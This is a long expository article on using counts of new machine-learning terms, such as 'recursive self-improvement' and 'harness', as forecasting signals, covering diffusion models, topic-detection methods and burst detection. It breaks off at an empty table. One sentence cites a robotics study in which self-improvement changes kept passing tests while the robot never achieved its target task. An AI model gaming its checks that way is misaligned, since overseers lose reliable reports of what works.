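# New technical terms in machine learning as a forecasting signal

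## The idea and what would count as evidence for it

Machine learning researchers often coin names for new methods, tasks and objects. Some people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) count how often these terms appear in papers, code and online discussion, and take a sharp rise as an early sign of where the field is going. The practice draws on technology forecasting and on scientometrics, the study of science through counts of its publications. Whether it works has to be tested, because a term's use might rise before, at the same time as, or after a change in what researchers work on or what AI systems can do.

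The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), for example, names a process in which an AI system gets better at producing further improvements to itself. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. For *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) searched for the phrase and its close variants in titles and abstracts on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. They found 173 records up to 17 October 2026. Only 20 dated from before 2026, and another 16 appeared between January and June of that year. There were 13 more in July and 18 in August, and then the number rose sharply to 51 in September and 55 in the first 17 days of October.

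A forecaster could conclude from these figures that even more papers will use the phrase next year, that researchers are moving their effort toward self-improving systems, or that AI is about to get much better at improving AI. Each conclusion is bolder than the one before and has less evidence behind it. Chen and colleagues read the papers in full and found 114 studies that ran and evaluated an improvement loop. Of these, 26 claimed that the improvement procedure itself had become better, which is the distinctly recursive part, but only four of the 26 compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points on the same budget. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey from the end of September, likewise found that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes improve how they make the next ones, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating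 self-improvement.

Even so, AI progress may well be speeding up. Salvaggio reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty. The estimate is based on test scores and could not have come from the phrase count.

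### Terms, topics and capabilities

A *term* is a word or fixed phrase that names a method, task, object or idea in a technical field. A *neologism* is a new term, or an old word that has taken on a new technical meaning. "Harness" is the second kind. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the word from the straps on a draught horse to the "test harness" that runs software under controlled conditions, then to the suites that score AI models, and finally to the "agent harness", the software around a language model that lets it use tools and carry out a task. All three technical senses are still in use, and a program that counts the word will add them together.

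A term's meaning can also widen while its spelling stays the same. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* reports that when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed recursive self-improvement in 2008, the phrase meant one AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. People now sometimes apply it to any automation of AI research. Staff at METR (2026) also blame competing definitions for a lot of confusion. Some of the growth in the phrase's use could therefore come from authors applying it to more things.

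A *topic* is a body of research on one subject, and it may not yet have a name. Salatino, Mannocci and Osborne (2021) point out in *Detection, Analysis, and Prediction of Research Topics with Scientific Knowledge Graphs* that one keyword can stand for several topics and one topic can have several labels.

A term can spread without marking a new topic. OpenAI published an article with "Harness engineering" in its title, about a team that spent five months building a product without typing any code by hand. The word "harness" occurs only once in the text. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the website of the software author Martin Fowler, raises the possibility that the label was an afterthought. A forecaster who counted titles would have taken the article as evidence of a new line of work.

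A practice can also exist before it has a name. "Context engineering" means deciding what information to put in front of a language model at each step. Breunig (2025), in *Why "Context Engineering" Matters*, observed that within a month the phrase drew more than a quarter of the search volume of the older "prompt engineering", and attributed the speed to people already doing the work without a name for it. Salatino (2019) calls the period before a community settles on a label the "embryonic" stage of a topic. A method that looks only for new words will miss that stage, but the stage may leave other traces. Salatino, Osborne and Motta (2017), in *How are topics born?*, found that collaboration between existing research areas happens at a faster pace before a new topic emerges from them.

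*Research direction* means how a field divides its effort among methods and problems. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It shows that work on safety, agents, and reasoning across text and images grew, while work on neural machine translation and graph-based methods levelled off. "Safety" and "agent" are old words, so tracking only new terms could have missed much of this shift.

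A *capability shift* is a marked gain by AI systems on a stated measure, such as a benchmark (a standard test) or the length of the tasks they complete. A term or topic can appear without such a gain. De Macedo's article on the word "harness" proposes a definition and measures no system's performance, but it still adds to any count of the word's use. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests while the robot never succeeded at the target task.

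### Three claims and how to test them

The readings of the RSI figures above are separate claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

The growth claim is that if a term's use is rising, it will keep rising. To test it, a researcher picks a rule for flagging terms, applies it using only the data available at some past date, and compares the flagged terms with unflagged ones of similar age and frequency. If the flagged terms grow more often afterwards, the claim gains support. If they grow no more often, or their use falls back to its usual rate, the claim fails. This is the easiest claim to check, because the signal and the outcome come from the same counts. It is also the least informative for a forecaster, because a hype term, one whose use grows faster than the work behind it, can easily pass the test.

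The direction claim is that a rising term precedes a change in how the field divides its effort. Effort has to be measured independently of the term, or the test is circular. One option is to classify papers by what their authors did, whatever vocabulary they used, and check whether the kind of work the term describes makes up a larger share of the field after the term takes off. A flat share would suggest that authors had relabelled existing work. A share that had already risen before the term appeared would also count against the claim, and Breunig's account of context engineering describes something close to that. In 24 of the 114 studies in the RSI census, the phrase served only as motivation, for instance when authors presented their work as a step toward it, so even a careful count of the phrase overstates the amount of work on what it describes.

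The capability claim, that a rising term precedes a capability shift, matters most for AI forecasting. A fair test starts from a dated list of gains, compiled without looking at the vocabulary, and checks whether related terms rose more often before those gains than when no gain followed. Equal rates would refute the claim, and so would terms that rise only once the gain is public. A single success story is weak evidence, because many words are growing in a fast-growing field, and anyone who looks back from a famous breakthrough will find one that was growing beforehand. A gain also need not bring a new term, since systems can improve a great deal when familiar methods are given more computing power.

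### Measuring a signal

Suppose that 1,000 new terms appear in a year and 50 of them are in wide use three years later. The *base rate*, the share of all new terms that succeed in this way, is 5 percent. If a method flags 40 of the 1,000 in advance and 10 of those succeed, its *precision*, the share of flagged terms that succeed, is 25 percent, five times what picking at random would average. Its *recall*, the share of successful terms that it flagged, is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent.

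Most new terms probably don't catch on. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) charted the names writers have given to the idea of AI speeding up its own development, and found that most were coined once and never reused, while a handful, such as "intelligence explosion", became shared vocabulary. There are also many candidate terms. *Paper Espresso* (Du and Huang, 2026) recorded 6,673 distinct topic labels among trending papers over 35 months, or about 190 a month.

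Precision and recall should be read together. Salatino and colleagues report both for Augur, a program that looks for clusters of existing topics about to produce a new one. For 2002, its precision was 0.82 and its recall 0.80. For 2009, recall was still 0.76, but precision had dropped to 0.09, so the program caught most of the listed new topics, but most of its predictions matched none of them. The list of new topics used to check the predictions stopped at 2011, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct predictions of topics that emerged later.

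*Lead time* is the interval between a signal and the event it is supposed to predict. If a term crosses a threshold in March and a benchmark score jumps in September, the lead time is six months. Salatino and colleagues found that academic papers on a computer science topic preceded company patents on it by 6.7 years on average, with a spread of 7.4 years. Academic papers came first for about 90 percent of topics, so the order is fairly dependable, but the spread makes the average a poor guide to when any one topic will reach industry.

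The last measure, *share*, is the number of papers containing a term divided by the number of all papers in the collection that year. If a term appears in 20 of 1,000 papers one year and 40 of 2,000 the next, its count doubles but its share stays at 2 percent. This correction matters a lot now because submissions are growing quickly. Contaldi (2026) found that arXiv received 33 percent more computer science submissions in January to September 2026 than in the same months of 2025, so a phrase whose count grew by a third over that period kept about the same share. RSI's jump from 13 papers in July to 51 in September is much too large to be explained by growth in submissions. Even so, 51 papers are only about 0.26 percent of the 19,618 computer science submissions that Contaldi counted for September.

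A signal can score well on several of these measures and still arrive too late. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" took off on social media after Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding tool. The phrase spread only after that gain, so it could not have warned anyone of the gain. A late signal still shows when a community noticed something and gives reviewers and historians a term to search for. It may also help predict a later event, such as next year's gains, but then the lead time runs from the signal to that event, and the earlier gain does not count as a hit.

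### From counting papers to FUSE

Suominen and Newman (2017), in *Exploring the fundamental conceptual units of technical emergence*, trace systematic technology forecasting to organisations such as the RAND Corporation after the Second World War. Scientometrics contributed ways of mapping research from its publications, including co-citation analysis, which tracks the papers that later authors cite together, and co-word analysis, which tracks the words that appear together. The main argument for watching vocabulary is that an article's words are available on the day it comes out, whereas the article can need up to five years to collect a significant number of citations.

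The most ambitious attempt to act on it came from IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. Its programme manager Dewey Murdick presented Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition, or FUSE, to prospective contractors in June 2010, and IARPA (2011) announced the launch in September 2011. Nextgov (2011) reported in *Spy Agency to use Data Mining to Spot Emerging Technologies* that the aim was to spot important technologies before their tipping point, because even well-funded government offices could not read the literature by hand. Teams led by Columbia University, Raytheon BBN Technologies and SRI International worked on software that would process papers and patents in English and Chinese, nominate terms that seemed to be emerging, and give the evidence for each nomination. IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)* states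 the underlying hypothesis that technical emergence leaves "discernible traces" in the public literature, and lists validation against real-world data as a separate challenge.

Suominen and Newman developed their approach with FUSE support. They track noun phrases and look for novelty, persistence, growth, and a community of users. Who uses a phrase matters as well as how many people do, since a phrase used only by its inventor's students is less informative than one that strangers picked up at a conference. They acknowledge that the approach has trouble with old words that take on new meanings ("harness" would be an example) and that it "cannot differentiate between good ideas and bad ideas". It therefore measures whether people adopt an idea, but not whether the idea works, which the capability claim depends on.

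AI forecasters later showed moderate interest in mining technical literature. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) asked experts to rate forecasting methods from 1 to 5. Literature mining scored 3.67 for importance, close to the average of 3.64 for all methods, and 4.0 for feasibility. Trend extrapolation scored higher on both, at 4.07 and 4.4. Only six people rated the importance of literature mining, and they disagreed widely, so these scores are a weak guide.

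### What the text sources record

arXiv records the title, abstract, authors, subject categories and submission date of each paper, which makes it the usual choice for dating a term. Counting still takes some care. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), a system for tracking phrases in abstracts, groups variants such as "RLVR" and "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" so that one method does not show up as two. Authors can list a paper in several categories, so adding category totals together counts some papers twice. And in October 2026, after a record 40,363 submissions in September, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. A term whose count falls after that date may have lost nothing but the extra papers of prolific authors.

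Conference proceedings contain only papers that reviewers accepted and usually come out once a year, so they are cleaner than arXiv but slower. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which tests an early-warning sign for new topics, uses 80,814 papers from five conferences. The yearly total rose about eightfold, from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, which is another reason to use shares of papers rather than raw counts. Authors at ACL, a language-processing conference, tend to label their work by task, while those at ICML, a general machine learning conference, tend to label it by method.

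Code repositories record what people have built and when they changed it. They can show that a technique is in use even where nobody uses the fashionable term for it, but someone has to read the code to find it. The source-code study *Harness Engineering* (2026) did this for eleven coding agents.

Forums, blogs and social media show what is getting attention. Du and Huang found that papers with the most novel topics drew twice the median number of upvotes, so novelty itself may attract attention on such sites, whatever the work's merit. But new terms can appear in these sources before they reach academic papers. "Harness engineering" entered circulation in February 2026, when the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto mentioned it in passing. Practitioners' guides followed by April, and academic papers came later.

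## Models of how new words spread

A term like "harness engineering" presumably spreads as readers pick it up from people who already use it. Researchers call this process diffusion and model it with much the same equations they use for epidemics and sales of new products. Any projection of a term's growth relies on an assumption about how the term spreads, and these equations make that assumption explicit enough to test.

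### Imitation, outside influence and repeated exposure

Losee (1995), in *The Development and Migration of Concepts from Donor to Borrower Disciplines*, modelled the growth of a scientific term with a logistic equation:

R = (c / p_m) · p_t · (p_m − p_t)

Here p_m is the number of people who might ever use the term, p_t is the number who have used it by time t, c is a constant that sets the speed, and R is the rate at which the number of users is rising. The last factor, p_m − p_t, is the number of people who have not yet used the term. Growth needs both users to spread the term and people left to learn it, so it is slow at the start and at the end. With 1,000 potential users and c set to 0.6 a year, a term with 10 users gains about 6 more a year. At 500 users it gains 150 a year, and at 990 it gains about 6 again. The number of users over time follows an S-shaped curve, and the early part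 of the curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth.

Losee tracked about 30 terms from 1974 onwards in databases of psychology, economics, mathematics, education and sociology papers, dividing each count by the number of documents from the same period. Use of "nonlinear" grew fastest around 1980 in mathematics and about four years later in economics. For "chaos", education lagged mathematics by about ten years. Losee took these lags as a measure of how quickly one field absorbs another's ideas, though he thought that showing the later field had borrowed from the earlier one would require citation analysis.

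The equation cannot represent decline, which is common in Losee's own data. Psychologists in the 1970s wrote about "minimal brain dysfunction". In the 1980s they switched to "attention deficit disorder", whose growth peaked around 1984, and then to "attention deficit hyperactivity disorder", which peaked around 1990. Losee suggested that the last term rose faster because psychologists found the concept more useful. But the American Psychiatric Association had also put the new name in its diagnostic manual, which can change a profession's vocabulary whether or not colleagues are copying one another.

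The Bass model, which dates from 1969 and is a standard tool for forecasting product sales, separates these two influences. In the form given in *Universal Bounds for Spreading on Networks* (2023), f is the fraction of the population that has adopted, and the rate of adoption is

df/dt = (1 − f) · (p + q·f)

The constant p measures outside influence, such as advertising or an official manual, which acts on everyone who has not yet adopted the new term. The product q·f measures imitation, which gets stronger as the number of adopters rises. If p is zero, the model reduces to Losee's equation, with q in place of c. Suppose p is 0.01, q is 0.6 and there are 1,000 potential users. When 10 people use the new term, outside influence brings in about 10 new users a year and imitation about 6. When 100 people use it, outside influence brings in 9 a year and imitation 54.

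For an AI term, the outside influence might be an announcement by a large company, such as the Anthropic report that preceded the spread of "recursive self-improvement" on social media.

*Extracting information from S-curves of language change* (2014) uses the Bass model to estimate how much outside influence and imitation each contributed to past changes in written language. Outside influence drove the German spelling reforms, which authorities imposed. It played only a minor role in the spelling of Russian names in the Latin alphabet and in most of the English verbs that are moving towards a regular past tense. These results suggest that causes can be inferred from a curve. In a term's first year, however, a forecaster has only the beginning of the curve, where the two influences are hardest to separate.

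In both models, a person can pick up a word from a single contact with a user, whereas in *complex contagion* a person adopts a word only after repeated exposure. Raeisi (2008), in *How long does it take a society to learn a new term?*, built a simple version in which each person has a threshold, the number of times they must hear a term before they start using it. In each round, a source outside the network tells the term to one person chosen at random. If that person has reached their threshold, they repeat the term to everyone they know, which counts as one hearing for each of those people. Raeisi ran this on a real network of collaborating physicists and on several artificial networks, with thresholds between 1 and 100. Every run produced an S-shaped curve. At first, nearly all hearings came from the outside source, because hardly anyone had heard the term often enough to repeat it.

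A more general way to describe the difference is a dose-response curve, which gives the strength of a person's response to a given amount of exposure. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano, 2026) uses the formula z^r / (θ^r + z^r), where z is the exposure, θ is the exposure that produces half the maximum response, and r sets the steepness. At a tenth of θ, the response is about 9 percent of its maximum if r is 1, but only about 1 percent if r is 2. At three times θ, it is 75 percent if r is 1 and 90 percent if r is 2. A term with the steeper curve would therefore get little use at first and then catch on quickly among people who hear it often. The paper adds that a steep curve alone does not represent exposure from several different people, which requires the model to count distinct contacts as well.

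People seem to adopt some new words after a single contact and others only after several, according to earlier studies cited in *The Road to Success* (Del Tredici and Fernández, 2018).

### Estimating the ceiling from early counts

A forecaster would most like to know the ceiling, p_m, because it separates a niche term from one that the whole field will use. Early counts contain very little information about it.

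Suppose a term appears in 10 papers in its first year, 20 in its second and 40 in its third, and the yearly count follows a logistic curve. A curve that passes through 10 and 20 with a ceiling of 1,000 papers a year reaches 39.6 in the third year. One with a ceiling of 10,000 reaches 39.96. Both round to 40, so the three counts fit either ceiling equally well, even though one is ten times the other.

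| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 39.6 | 39.96 |
| 4 | 77 | 80 |
| 5 | 144 | 158 |
| 6 | 254 | 312 |
| 7 | 407 | 605 |
| 8 | 581 | 1,143 |

Even if papers arrive independently of one another, a count that averages 80 will often be 9 higher or lower by chance, which is three times the gap in year four. The gap of 14 in year five is only slightly larger than the chance variation. The two curves don't separate clearly until year six, and by then the smaller term has already reached a quarter of its final size. Real growth is also less regular than a logistic curve, so in practice clear separation would probably take longer.

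Marketing researchers noticed this problem with the Bass model decades ago. Their estimates of the final number of buyers could change dramatically even halfway through a product's spread, and many of them blamed their fitting methods. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proved that the difficulty is in the problem itself. No unbiased method can estimate the final number of adopters, N, well until roughly N^(2/3) of them have adopted, which is about 100 adopters if N is 1,000 and about 460 if N is 10,000.

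Those fractions of the total are small, but they take a long time to reach. When imitation drives the spread, adoption grows exponentially at first, so the time needed to reach a given size is proportional to the logarithm of that size. The logarithm of N^(2/3) is two-thirds of the logarithm of N, so a forecaster has to wait about two-thirds of the time it takes to reach the peak rate of adoption. The wait is shorter if outside influence drives much of the adoption. Amazon sales data and COVID-19 case counts both showed the pattern that Baek and colleagues had predicted.

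The same analysis also shows that the rate of imitation is easy to estimate from a small number of early adopters. Forecasters can therefore use early counts to tell how fast a term is spreading, but not how widely it will eventually be used. By October 2026, for example, it was obvious how fast "recursive self-improvement" was spreading, but not how common it would become.

Baek and colleagues also point out that a forecaster can get around the limit by using outside information about N, as they did to produce early county-level COVID-19 forecasts for the United States. For a new term in machine learning, this information might be the number of papers in its subfield or the final sizes of similar past terms. It would help only as far as the comparison holds, and a few terms outgrow the subfield they started in.

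### Which words last

A researcher can also measure what fraction of words with a certain early history lasted, instead of fitting a curve. *Anatomy of scientific evolution* (Yun, Kim and Jeong, 2014) did this for scientific and technical words in a Google Books collection of about 8 million books. Its list of 7,588 words came from a science dictionary, journals and patents. A word counted as lasting if it was still in common use when the data ended in 2008 and seemed likely to remain so. Of the scientific words that had passed a frequency of one in a million before 1920, 90.4 percent lasted, compared with 61.7 percent for one in ten million and 52.4 percent for one in a hundred million. Among words of all kinds that passed one in a million, only 35.1 percent lasted.

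As a signal, crossing the one-in-a-million line has a precision of 90.4 percent. That is impressive, but the base rate was also high, since more than half of the words that had barely appeared in books went on to last. The word list may explain some of this. It was drawn partly from a dictionary, and dictionaries tend to leave out forgotten words, so it will contain fewer failures than scientists produced. A word reaches one in a million words across all English books only when it is already well known outside its field. The study also covers only single words, so it would miss a phrase like "context engineering".

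A slow start also doesn't mean that a word will fail. "Biofuel" took 58 years to become widely used and "toxicologist" took 166. Among scientific words that eventually fell out of use, Yun and colleagues found a threshold in early growth. Words that became common too slowly to reach it almost all had brief lives. Words just past it split into two groups, one of which lasted at least twenty times as long as the other. A forecaster would have had trouble telling which group one of these words belonged to.

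Yun and colleagues also used word frequencies from 2000 to 2008 to predict which current words would last, then counted web pages containing them from 2008 to 2013. The predicted words started out on 29 times as many pages as randomly chosen scientific words, and the ratio rose to 41.8. This supports the growth claim, though the comparison words were much rarer to begin with. They gave "tsunami" a 97.1 percent probability of lasting. The word will probably last because tsunamis will keep happening, so its persistence is not evidence that anyone has become better at predicting or stopping them. A lasting machine learning term could likewise name a problem that nobody has solved.

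Studies of online forums follow words from much nearer their first use. Zhu and Jurgens (2021) compared Reddit communities in *The structure of online social networks modulates the rate of lexical change* and found that the size of a community's network was the most prominent factor in both the creation and the survival of new words. Larger communities have more people to coin words and keep using them, so the rapid growth of machine learning should increase the number of new terms that survive, even if nothing else about the field changes.

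However, community size cannot explain why one word does better than another in the same forum. Stewart and Eisenstein (2018), in *Making "fetch" happen*, found that words used in more linguistic contexts, combined freely with many other words rather than confined to a set phrase, grew faster and survived longer. The number of different people using a word probably mattered less than earlier researchers had thought. Linguistic spread was important in all four tests listed in the 2017 version of the paper, which included predicting whether a word would grow or decline and estimating when its popularity would begin to fall.

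Del Tredici and Fernández studied how a word's spread depends on who uses it. They followed 7,962 introductions of slang, such as "idk" for "I don't know", in 20 Reddit communities with about 10 million users in all. They measured a word's success by the proportion of members using it, and the strength of a tie between two members by how many contacts they had in common. The people who introduced new words tended to be well-connected members with many fairly weak ties. Members of tight-knit groups, who made up 15 to 20 percent of each community, then helped the words to spread, but only if they kept using them. In the Android forum, a word that a member with strong ties had used in one month had a 50 percent chance of spreading further over the next six months. After six consecutive months of such use, the chance was 81 percent. When the users had only weak ties, the chance stayed at about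 45 percent however long they used the word.

These patterns had some predictive power. Del Tredici and Fernández trained a program to sort words into successes and failures using only the tie strength of their users, and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. With three months of data the program scored 0.62, against 0.58 for weighted random guessing. With six months it scored 0.68, and with a year or two about 0.76. The signal was therefore weakest early on, when a forecast would be most useful. Even these scores are probably too high. The slang came from a dictionary, which leaves out words that nobody recorded, and the researchers dropped borderline cases that had grown only a little. They also tested the program on a random tenth of the words rather than on words from later years.

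Scientific ideas are a closer match to machine learning terms than slang is. *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used new terms to identify nearly 60,000 ideas that entered the literature between 1993 and 2016, and traced them through 38 million publications. The ideas that spread furthest reached authors who had no connection with one another, kept a consistent meaning, appeared alongside prominent ideas and fitted into existing research traditions. If the same holds in AI, the competing definitions of "recursive self-improvement" should hinder its spread, although its rapid rise in 2026 suggests that a term can spread widely without a consistent meaning. The four conditions mattered more later in an idea's spread, so here too the early signs are less informative.

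The breadth of a concept's sources may also help predict how widely it will spread. *Forecasting Conceptual Diffusion in Science* (2026), a study of quantum computing, tracks pairs of concepts that appear together in papers. Pairs that drew on diverse earlier work spread more widely, while some long-standing pairs, such as superconducting qubits and Josephson junctions, were cited mostly within their own circle. A forecaster who counted only papers could easily mistake growth within one circle for wider spread.

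The models above start once a word exists. *Where New Words Are Born* (Ryskina, Rabinovich et al., 2020) examines where new words come from. It compares nouns that were at least 20 times as frequent in American English texts from 1990 to 2012 as in texts from 1800 to 1989 with nouns of similar length and frequency whose use had been stable. The words closest in meaning to the new nouns had been growing in frequency faster than those closest to the stable nouns. For instance, "renewables" arose near words such as "synfuel" that people were already using more and more. Interest in a subject was therefore often rising before the new word for it took hold, which makes new terms less useful as an early warning. Because the study covers general English and selects words that succeeded, it cannot show which new words will fail.

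### What total counts leave undetermined

Most of the evidence on AI terms consists of totals, such as the number of papers a year that contain a phrase. Area and colleagues worked out what can be learned from totals alone. They break the expected count of a new word into four factors multiplied together:

- the size of the collection;
- the proportion of people who use the word;
- how often each user writes it;
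- the chance that the collection records it.

Counts alone cannot separate the share of people who use a term, the rate at which they use it, and the fraction of uses that a search catches, because these affect the expected total only through their product. If 20 percent of people use a word at a rate of 0.1, the expected count is the same as if 10 percent use it at a rate of 0.2. If the number of papers containing a term doubles, it could mean that twice as many people use it, that the same users are writing twice as much, or that the search has started to catch a variant spelling.

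There is a similar problem with the rates of adoption and abandonment. In the simplest version of their model, β is the rate at which people pick up a word from its users, μ is the rate at which users drop it, and f is the proportion of people using it:

df/dt = β·f·(1 − f) − μ·f

While f is small, the factor (1 − f) is close to 1 and the equation is approximately df/dt = (β − μ)·f, so early growth depends only on the difference between the two rates. The final proportion of users is 1 − μ/β, which depends on their ratio and so can't be determined from early growth alone. Suppose β is 0.5 and μ is 0.1 for one word, and β is 1.0 and μ is 0.6 for another. Both start out growing at 0.4 a year, and their early counts look the same, but the final proportion is 80 percent for the first word and 40 percent for the second.

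Different rates can also produce nearly identical curves when words spread between communities, such as countries. Area and colleagues fitted their model to newspaper data and found that two quite different sets of rates for adoption, abandonment and spread between countries gave curves that never differed by more than 0.14 percent. In principle, a long and varied record would distinguish such sets of rates, because their curves diverge once a large proportion of people use the word, but the difference can be too small to measure. Even with simulated data, where Area and colleagues knew the true rates, their estimates of the abandonment rate were typically off by about two-thirds of its value.

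They then tested the models on real words. Starting from 466 candidate new words and phrases in Spanish, they kept the 144 that had appeared in several countries, had enough years of data and had first appeared in 1995 or later. The counts came from press archives in Spain, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia and Chile. For each word or phrase, they hid one country's counts, fitted the models to the other four countries and scored how well each model reproduced the hidden counts. They compared the models with a constant-rate baseline, which assumes that a word always makes up the same fraction of newspaper text. The baseline scored better than a diffusion model with no spread between countries on 121 of the 144 (84 percent). It scored better on 123 when they added such spread, and on 135 (94 percent) when they also added a shared worldwide shock. A simple trend line beat the baseline on only 65 of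 the 141 words and phrases for which they could compute a score.

The diffusion models did poorly, but the test had limits. The models had to reconstruct a missing country's counts over the whole period from the other countries' known counts, so the test did not measure forecasting. Most of the words were very rare, and for 82 of them the fitting procedure set the starting level in the country of origin higher than the data supported. The model also treated every pair of countries as equally connected. In simulations where words spread between communities, the same kind of comparison picked the right model in all 24 runs, so the method can detect diffusion when the data are rich enough. Area and colleagues conclude that their results neither establish nor refute that words spread by contact.

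The result also concerns press words, such as "brexit" and "feminicidio", and may not carry over to machine learning terms. Some of those rise from a handful of papers to dozens within months, and a constant rate would miss that growth. The baseline is still useful, and a forecaster who claims that a diffusion model can predict a term's share next year should first show that it beats the guess that the share will stay the same.

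Unlike newspaper totals, machine learning papers list their authors, so a forecaster can count how many separate groups use a term and how often each one returns to it. Area and colleagues say that telling wide use from heavy use would require repeated observations of identified people. Such counts would have helped with the two words in the example above, because a term that people keep dropping has many authors who used it once and never again.

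## How emerging topics are detected

The growth models in the previous section start from a term that someone has already picked out. Detection is the earlier step, in which a program searches thousands of papers and returns a short list of terms or topics that seem to be starting to grow quickly. The program needs a computable definition of "emerging", and researchers have not agreed on one.

### What counts as emerging

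Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, searched for publications with phrases such as "emerging technology" in their titles. They found 2,201 and narrowed these, together with works that the publications cited, to 12 studies that helped to define the idea. The 12 did not agree. Some stressed the economic benefits that a technology might bring, and others stressed how uncertain its future was. Rotolo and colleagues combined them into five attributes:

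- radical novelty, in how the technology works or what it is for;
- relatively fast growth;
- coherence, meaning that the work holds together over time;
- prominent impact on the economy or society;
- uncertainty and ambiguity about how it will turn out.

Novelty is the first attribute of an emerging topic to become detectable, because the earliest papers may already contain a new word or an unusual combination of old ones. Analysts may disagree about whether the novelty is radical or just the next step in an existing line of work. Growth takes at least two periods to measure, and coherence can't be measured until there are enough papers to form a group. Impact comes last, and Rotolo and colleagues define most of it as lying in the future. Uncertainty is high from the start, but counting papers doesn't measure it.

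*A bibliometric model for identifying emerging research topics* (Wang, 2018) adapted this definition from technologies to research topics. It kept novelty, fast growth and coherence, dropped uncertainty, and replaced prominent impact with scientific impact, measured by citations. This makes impact easier to calculate, but citations take years to accumulate.

Novelty and growth also tend to occur at different stages of a topic. He and Chen (2018), in *Predictive Effects of Novelty Measured by Temporal Embeddings*, describe topics as typically most novel just before they emerge, when hardly anyone works on them, and less novel as papers accumulate. A method that requires clear growth will therefore tend to find topics that specialists already know about, while one that relies on novelty alone will pick up many ideas that never develop further.

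### Growth ratios

The simplest methods compare how often a term appears in an earlier and a later period. Liu and Porter (2020), in *A 3-dimensional Analysis for Evaluating Technology Emergence Indicators*, refined one that grew out of the FUSE programme. The input is ten years of paper titles and abstracts from one field, from which software extracts words and phrases. The first three years are the base period and the last seven are the active period. A term stays on the list if it passes these checks:

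- it appears in at least three different years and in at least seven papers during the active period;
- it appears in fewer than 15 percent of the base-period papers;
- its growth from the base period to the active period is at least 1.5 times the field's growth;
- more than one organisation uses it;
- it is not so common that it simply names the field.

The growth check adjusts for differences in how fast fields grow. Papers on dye-sensitised solar cells were 9.39 times as numerous in the active period as in the base period, so a term in that field had to grow about 14-fold to pass. In non-linear programming, a slow-growing branch of applied mathematics, a term had to grow only about 4.4-fold.

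Each surviving term then gets a score for its recent trend. The score compares the last three years of the active period with the first three, the last two years with the two before them, and the final year with the year three years earlier, all adjusted for the size of the field. Terms that score at least 1.77 go on the final list, which had 56 terms for non-linear programming and 204 for solar cells.

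The growth check is weaker than it looks, because many rare terms appear only in the active period and their growth from zero passes any threshold. When Liu and Porter raised the required growth multiple from 1.5 to 9.5 in a third dataset, on drug delivery with nanoparticles, the share of terms that passed the novelty and growth checks fell by less than 15 percent. Raising the required number of organisations had a much bigger effect, removing about 8 percent of the terms for each organisation added.

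The top term in non-linear programming was "production", and "operating cost" and "manufacturer" were also in the top ten. None of these is a new technical term, but Liu and Porter read them as a sign that the field was moving from basic to applied research.

Ghaemmaghami, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2022), in *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model*, applied a similar approach to 4,992 AI papers from 2010 to 2019, adding measures of collaboration, citations and mentions in patents. "Convolutional neural network" and "deep reinforcement learning" scored highest, but the list also included "random forest", a method from 2001, and "health care". A domain expert judged the list better than one from an earlier version of the FUSE-derived score, which had put "machine learning" first. The comparison was not quite fair, because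 "machine learning" was one of the search phrases Ghaemmaghami and colleagues had used to collect the papers, and Liu and Porter's last check is meant to remove such terms. The scores also relied on patents from 2018 and 2019, so nobody could have calculated them early in the decade, when a warning about convolutional networks would have been useful.

Another option is to predict future counts directly. *Forecasting Emerging Trends from Scientific Literature* (Asooja, Bordea and colleagues, 2016) used regression on keyword scores from past editions of a language-resources conference to predict which keywords would be prominent at later ones. There were too few past conferences for standard time-series methods, a common problem in young fields.

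### Bursts

Burst detection, which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg introduced in 2002, gives the date when a term took off, which growth ratios don't do because they compare fixed blocks of years. It assumes that a term is always in either a normal state, where it appears in papers at its usual rate, p₀, or a burst state, where it appears at a higher rate, p₁, often set at twice p₀. The method uses the number of papers containing the term, r, and the total number of papers, d, in each period to find the start and end dates of each burst.

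Each state has a cost in each period, which is higher the less likely the observed count would be at that state's rate:

cost = −ln [ C(d, r) · p^r · (1 − p)^(d − r) ]

Here C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r papers out of d, and p is p₀ or p₁. The method also adds a penalty for entering the burst state, usually the natural logarithm of the number of periods, but none for returning to normal. The program then finds the sequence of states with the lowest total penalty. Without the entry penalty, it would declare a burst in every year that was slightly above average.

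Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and a term appears in 40 of its 8,000 papers over eight years. The term's usual rate is 0.005, and the burst rate is 0.01. The table shows how much better the burst rate fits each year's count than the usual rate does.

| Year | Papers with the term | Saving from the burst state |
|---|---|---|
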